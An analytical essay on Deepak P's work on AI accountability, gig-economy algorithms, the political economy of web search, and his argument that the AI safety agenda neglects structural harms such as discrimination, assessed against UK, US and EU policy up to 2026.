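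Deepak P has studied this problem with Marc Elliott, partly in papers with MacCarthaigh. Accountability usually means that someone who made a decision has to explain it to someone who can object, as when a benefits office defends a refusal before a tribunal. If a chatbot handled the claim first, the official may be defending an assessment that she didn't make and can't reconstruct. Their 2024 paper is about how generative AI complicates this relationship. In 2025 they matched the main schools of AI to different types of accountability, and Elliott and Deepak P also wrote a paper on uncertainty in public-sector AI.

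### Gig work

Deepak P's *The AI Triple Whammy* (2025) is about how algorithms harm workers in the gig economy. He uses "gig economy" to mean casual labour in fields such as transport, domestic help, programming and holiday lets.

There is plenty of recent evidence of harm to gig workers, but much of it isn't specifically about algorithms. For Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026), researchers spoke to workers in ten countries. In Beirut, a passenger held a knife to the throat of a 74-year-old Uber driver and stole his car. The driver had no sick leave or compensation and had to rely on his siblings. In India, a worker injured on the job paid his own medical bills. These workers lacked employee protections and would have been just as exposed if a human dispatcher had sent them the work.

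Pay is a better test of whether the algorithm matters, because a human dispatcher could hardly set a separate price for every driver and trip. According to Green European Journal's *Gigification*, drivers who put their phones side by side found that the app offered them different rates for the same trip 63% of the time. The experiment doesn't show why the offers differed, or whether the same drivers kept losing out.

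Algorithms also control when and how people work. IT for Change's *There's no ghost in the machine* describes a model in which platforms cut work into standard pieces, monitor workers constantly and require them to be online to get any work. Many Indian platforms now allocate work by time slots. Williams and Rani (2026), in *Resilience through resistance*, add that workers are not passive and find ways to navigate this control. Many workers also value the flexibility.

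Indian gig workers seem less worried that machines will replace them. In Asianet Newsable's *IIT Madras report unpacks AI's role in managing India's gig workers*, a warehouse employee laughs at the idea, because a robot won't dodge potholes or climb stairs. The IIT Madras report proposes a digital identity that would let workers take their ratings and work history from one platform to another. This might reduce a platform's hold over them, since they could leave without losing their reputation.

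Deepak P's 2024 paper *Mattanchery vs. Chellanam* is about the politics of randomness in allocating work. Mattanchery is a crowded old trading quarter of Kochi, and Chellanam is a fishing village down the coast. If a delivery app has one order for each place and two riders waiting at the restaurant, the rider sent to Mattanchery will probably find another order nearby, while the one sent to Chellanam may ride back unpaid. When the app has no reason to prefer either rider, who earns more depends on chance.

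There is a reasonable case for leaving such things to chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) supports randomness in algorithmic decisions about scarce resources, and cites lotteries for school places and COVID-19 treatments. In delivery work, luck also mostly evens out because riders get many orders. If a rider gets 20 orders a day and each has an even chance of being good, she will get seven or fewer good ones on about one day in eight. Over 500 orders, her total of good ones will typically differ from the average by about 4.5%.

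But a rider who needs today's earnings for today's food can't wait for 500 orders. However fairly the app spreads the bad trips, somebody still has to ride back from Chellanam unpaid. The platform could pay for the return journey, but a lottery between riders doesn't address whether it should. I expect anyone interested in the politics of platforms to care more about that question than about the lottery.

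### Web search, ChatGPT and Marx

Deepak P's most explicit economic analysis of a technology is about search engines. In *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024), Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes argue that ranking pages by links has changed the web in ways that favour capital.

Early search engines mostly matched the words in a query to the words on a page. Website owners exploited this by stuffing pages with keywords, sometimes in hidden text. Google's PageRank relied on links instead. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, especially if those pages score highly themselves. The search engine uses this score and also checks that the page matches the query.

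The three describe the effect with Marx's distinction between use-value (how useful something is) and exchange-value (what it sells for on the market). A good guide to Kochi's ferries is useful to a tourist. Once links raise its ranking and a higher ranking brings in advertising money, a link to the guide also has exchange-value, even if no tourist clicks on it. They call this the commodification of links and connect it to unpaid digital labour, environmental waste and the declining quality of search results.

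The mechanism is plausible, but people were already stuffing pages with keywords to profit from search engines before links mattered. Deepak P and colleagues accept that any stand-in for relevance can be gamed, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. So some of the damage they attribute to links may come from advertising, and would have followed from any ranking method that could earn website owners a lot of money.

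In *ChatGPT is not OK! That's not (just) because it lies* (2023), Deepak P argued that the falsehoods ChatGPT produced, the focus of much early criticism, were only part of what was wrong with it. That year he also wrote a chapter on corporate ideas of AI and the need for structural reform, for a book about data justice in India.

He has also written books in Malayalam for readers outside universities. The title of the 2023 book means "Socio-political Life in the AI Era". The 2024 book is about the ideas in Marx's *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that Marx never published. Writers on automation often cite a passage in which Marx describes machinery as the accumulated knowledge of society, which capital has taken over and uses to control workers.

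In his author note for *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, Deepak P describes his current research as analysing AI and data science "through the prism of Marxist political economy".

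## Why does he call AI safety necessary but insufficient?

In November 2023 the UK hosted an AI safety summit for 28 countries and technology executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Around the same time, the White House issued an executive order requiring AI developers to share safety results with the government, and the UK and US each announced an AI safety institute.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that an AI system could meet the demands of this agenda and still treat people unjustly. He posted an expanded version of the short journal article in March 2024. Its argument runs as follows:

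1. Governments and companies are driving the agenda. Researchers had already spent a decade on fairness, accountability and AI's effects on society, and had set up several conferences and journals on these subjects, but they had little part in it.
2. "Safe" software could mean software that works as intended, software that resists attackers, or software that does no visible harm.
3. Suppose a program rejects a job applicant for reasons that track her gender or race. The program may be doing what its developers specified, and nobody has hacked it. She can't see why it rejected her, so the harm isn't visible either.
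4. To catch this, people need to see the program's code and training data, its objectives (such as efficiency or profit), or the reasons for each decision. The safety agenda requires none of these.
5. Companies can therefore call a discriminatory or exploitative system "safe", which makes it respectable.

He calls what happened to the applicant structural harm, meaning harm such as discrimination or exploitation that a system causes when working normally, often unnoticed. His other examples include predictive policing, insurance pricing and the pay that gig work apps set.

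He supports the word "insufficient" in the paper's title with the applicant and the missing transparency. He supports "possibly problematic" with the "safe" label and his claim that talk of safety had already influenced the EU's AI Act. He gives very little support for "necessary". In the paper, he only remarks that everyone would like AI to be safe. In *AI safety*, a version he wrote for the Indian news site Policy Circle, he calls the safety movement a "necessary foundation for discussion" but doesn't explain why.

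### Who set the agenda

Deepak P is right that the summit left people out. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, complained that the guest list omitted groups that AI systems were already harming.

The summit also marked a change for Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that from 2016 onwards UK politicians worried mainly about bias, data protection and the power of large technology companies. In 2018, a House of Lords committee considered superintelligence and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". But these worries led to few rules specific to AI, because ministers preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. The safety agenda drew attention away from discrimination, but it didn't replace strong AI rules on the subject.

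His claim about scholars needs more qualification. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published by 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the number of papers per year had risen steadily since 2016. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and the rest mostly concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity. So academics had been working on AI safety for years, but mostly on making software work as intended and resist attackers, a focus Deepak P considers too narrow.

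The evidence is better for his view that safety research and research on social harm are largely separate. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because each paper could go in only one category and research on discrimination counted as ethics.

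### What governments meant by safety

The paper's three meanings of safety don't cover everything governments were promising in 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, a discussion paper before the summit listed societal impacts as one of three key areas of risk. Chen (2023) points out in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the US executive order dealt with AI's harms in housing, work and education. Deepak P mentions only the order's requirement to share safety results with the government.

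He acknowledges that official documents mention human rights, dignity and unaccountable power, but he sees hardly any practical plans for addressing them. That was a fair criticism of the UK but is less fair to the US order, which he needed to examine in more detail.

He also misreads the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. He quotes its statement that there is "no common standard in quality or consistency" to suggest that safety might partly mean ordinary quality control. The statement is about the safety research that AI developers carry out themselves, not the quality of their software.

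### Would transparency have helped?

The job applicant is his best example, but the kinds of transparency he lists might not reveal what happened to her. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the program shortlists 200 women and 300 men. A rejected woman asks why and is told that the reason was a two-year gap in her employment, which may sound reasonable to her. To understand what happened, she would also need to know that many more women than men have such gaps, and that the program shortlists men at one and a half times the rate of women.

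The easiest way to find this out is to count the results by gender. A difference in rates doesn't prove discrimination, but it can help people decide where to look, and the employer can publish the rates without revealing any code. Deepak P doesn't include such figures among his kinds of transparency, which is surprising because his work on fair clustering relied on similar comparisons between groups.

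He describes the applicant's case as "misalignment" because the program doesn't reflect society's values. But alignment is one of the main subjects of AI safety research, and so is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The definition of safety research that Silva used includes both. Deepak P's complaint that safety debates hardly mention visibility is therefore much more accurate about the government initiatives than about the research field. Even so, interpretability research mostly helps developers understand their models, and a rejected applicant may never hear what they found.

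Transparency is less useful against exploitation. In the Policy Circle article, Deepak P imagines a ride-hailing app called Suber that picks the most reliable driver for each customer. One driver, Alex, loses work because of low ratings that aren't his fault. Another driver, Ravi, gets the job, but the app takes much of the fare. An explanation might help Alex challenge his ratings, but Ravi probably already knows how much the app takes. He needs better terms, and seeing the source code won't help him negotiate them.

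### Did talk of safety change the EU AI Act?

The paper is weakest where Deepak P compares the draft Act of April 2021 with a press release the European Parliament issued in December 2023. He finds that the draft mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, whereas the Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe". He concludes that the safety agenda was already leading regulators to give less priority to structural harm.

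A draft law and a press release are different kinds of document, so a change in wording between them is poor evidence. The wording also wasn't new. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the original proposal, lists the proposal's first objective as ensuring that AI systems on the EU market "are safe" and respect fundamental rights.

Lawmakers kept the safety of people in the final text of the Act, which came into force in August 2024, after he had written the paper. The Act's purposes, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 1*, include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights from the harmful effects of AI.

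Lawmakers also included a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. According to AlgoSoc, this right entered the Act with little discussion while people argued over other provisions. It gave people some of the transparency that Deepak P wanted.

### The "safe" label

He doesn't give a case of a company using a safety label to defend an exploitative system. He infers the danger partly from technology executives' enthusiasm for AI safety, since they would be unlikely to support an agenda that threatened their dominance. Their support is a reason for suspicion, but it might also come from fear of the risks. In the Policy Circle article, he also suggests a commercial motive, which is that large companies could use "Safe AI" labels to compete with smaller ones that struggle to meet the standards.

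Brian J. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, had made a similar argument in November 2023. Chen drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of US civil rights policy under President Truman. His administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem more legitimate, and that reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen feared that people campaigning against AI's harms would similarly get audits and risk assessments, while companies kept extracting data and weakening workers' power.

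Deepak P mostly asserts that a safety policy could make a harmful practice more respectable. Chen's comparison shows how that could happen, but it's a historical analogy and doesn't show that this is happening with AI.

### Catastrophic risk and what to call it

Deepak P doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in the paper. Many safety researchers worry mainly about such risks, such as that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or that people could lose control of a very capable system. The Policy Circle article mentions reports that OpenAI researchers had warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity, but doesn't consider whether such a threat is plausible.

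This matters because he calls structural harm "the most potent negative consequence from AI". He can't establish that without comparing structural harm with the other harms AI could cause. Someone who thinks AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone could accept everything he says about the job applicant and still want governments to put catastrophic risk first.

Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Silva objects that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, is catastrophic too. Extinction would be worse than biased hiring, but a government can try to prevent both, and Tegmark's remark doesn't show that governments have to choose.

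Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Deepak P's paper, but there is a related, wider dispute about what "AI safety" should mean. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported for Semafor that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI makes fair loans. Yudkowsky thinks they are different problems, and suspects that people working on bias are broadening the term to undermine work on extinction. Deepak P, by contrast, suspects that powerful companies benefit from a narrow meaning.

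Albergotti agrees with Yudkowsky about separate names and compares AI safety with workplace safety. The US agency that protects workers from physical harm isn't responsible for retraining people who lose their jobs or for preventing discrimination. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that AI safety had always covered a broad range of harms and that the UK had tried to narrow it.

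Separate names would resolve much of Deepak P's worry about labels. If a hiring program were certified only as unable to help anyone build a weapon, an employer could hardly use the certificate to answer a discrimination complaint. The risk comes from testing for a few dangers and then calling the product "safe" without qualification.

One could also keep the broad name and expand the tests. Kasirzadeh wants policymakers to keep watching for unlikely catastrophes while concentrating on risks they can already measure. Her proposals include a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and independent bodies that audit models. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a philosophical case for including bias, surveillance and economic harm in the field.

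Kasirzadeh's approach could help the job applicant if auditors looked for discrimination. It would do less for Ravi, because the app can pass every audit and still take most of his fare. A broader list of risks would not fully address Deepak P's concern with who profits from AI.

### What has changed since 2024

His best evidence comes from the UK, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute had previously focused partly on bias and misinformation, according to Meyer (2025) in Fortune. Critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social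 effects of AI.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, Deepak P had good reason to doubt the earlier promises about society. But the new name makes his worry about labels less pressing, since "security" suggests narrower checks than "safety".

In 2025, California passed a transparency law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. This gives the public more information than the US executive order did. But the law focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so it doesn't help a job applicant find out why a program rejected her.

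The companies' own safety frameworks have a similar gap. Silva finds that most set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. The exceptions are NVIDIA, whose framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

The EU AI Act goes furthest towards what Deepak P asked for. The table shows its requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring. The requirements come from the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the technical documents a developer must prepare, and *Article 86*, which sets out the right to an explanation.

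| What he wants people to see | What the Act requires | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and training data | A description of the design and the data, but not publication of the code | Regulators |
| Objectives | A record of what the system is meant to optimise | Regulators |
| Reasons for each decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request |

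Developers must also document the system's possible discriminatory effects and its accuracy for particular groups. This documentation could reveal the pattern in the hiring example, but a regulator would see it, not the applicant.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules that classify such systems as high-risk start on the same date, so it's doubtful whether an applicant can use the right to an explanation before then, though EU data protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions.

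The 2026 regulation also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But it does not require them to check for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and the burden of compliance. The wider motive was to make European companies more competitive, which fits Deepak P's concern about profit better than his claim about the influence of AI safety. A private employer may also be able to avoid the new requirements for longer, because they won't apply to a hiring system that is on the market before December 2027 until its design changes significantly.
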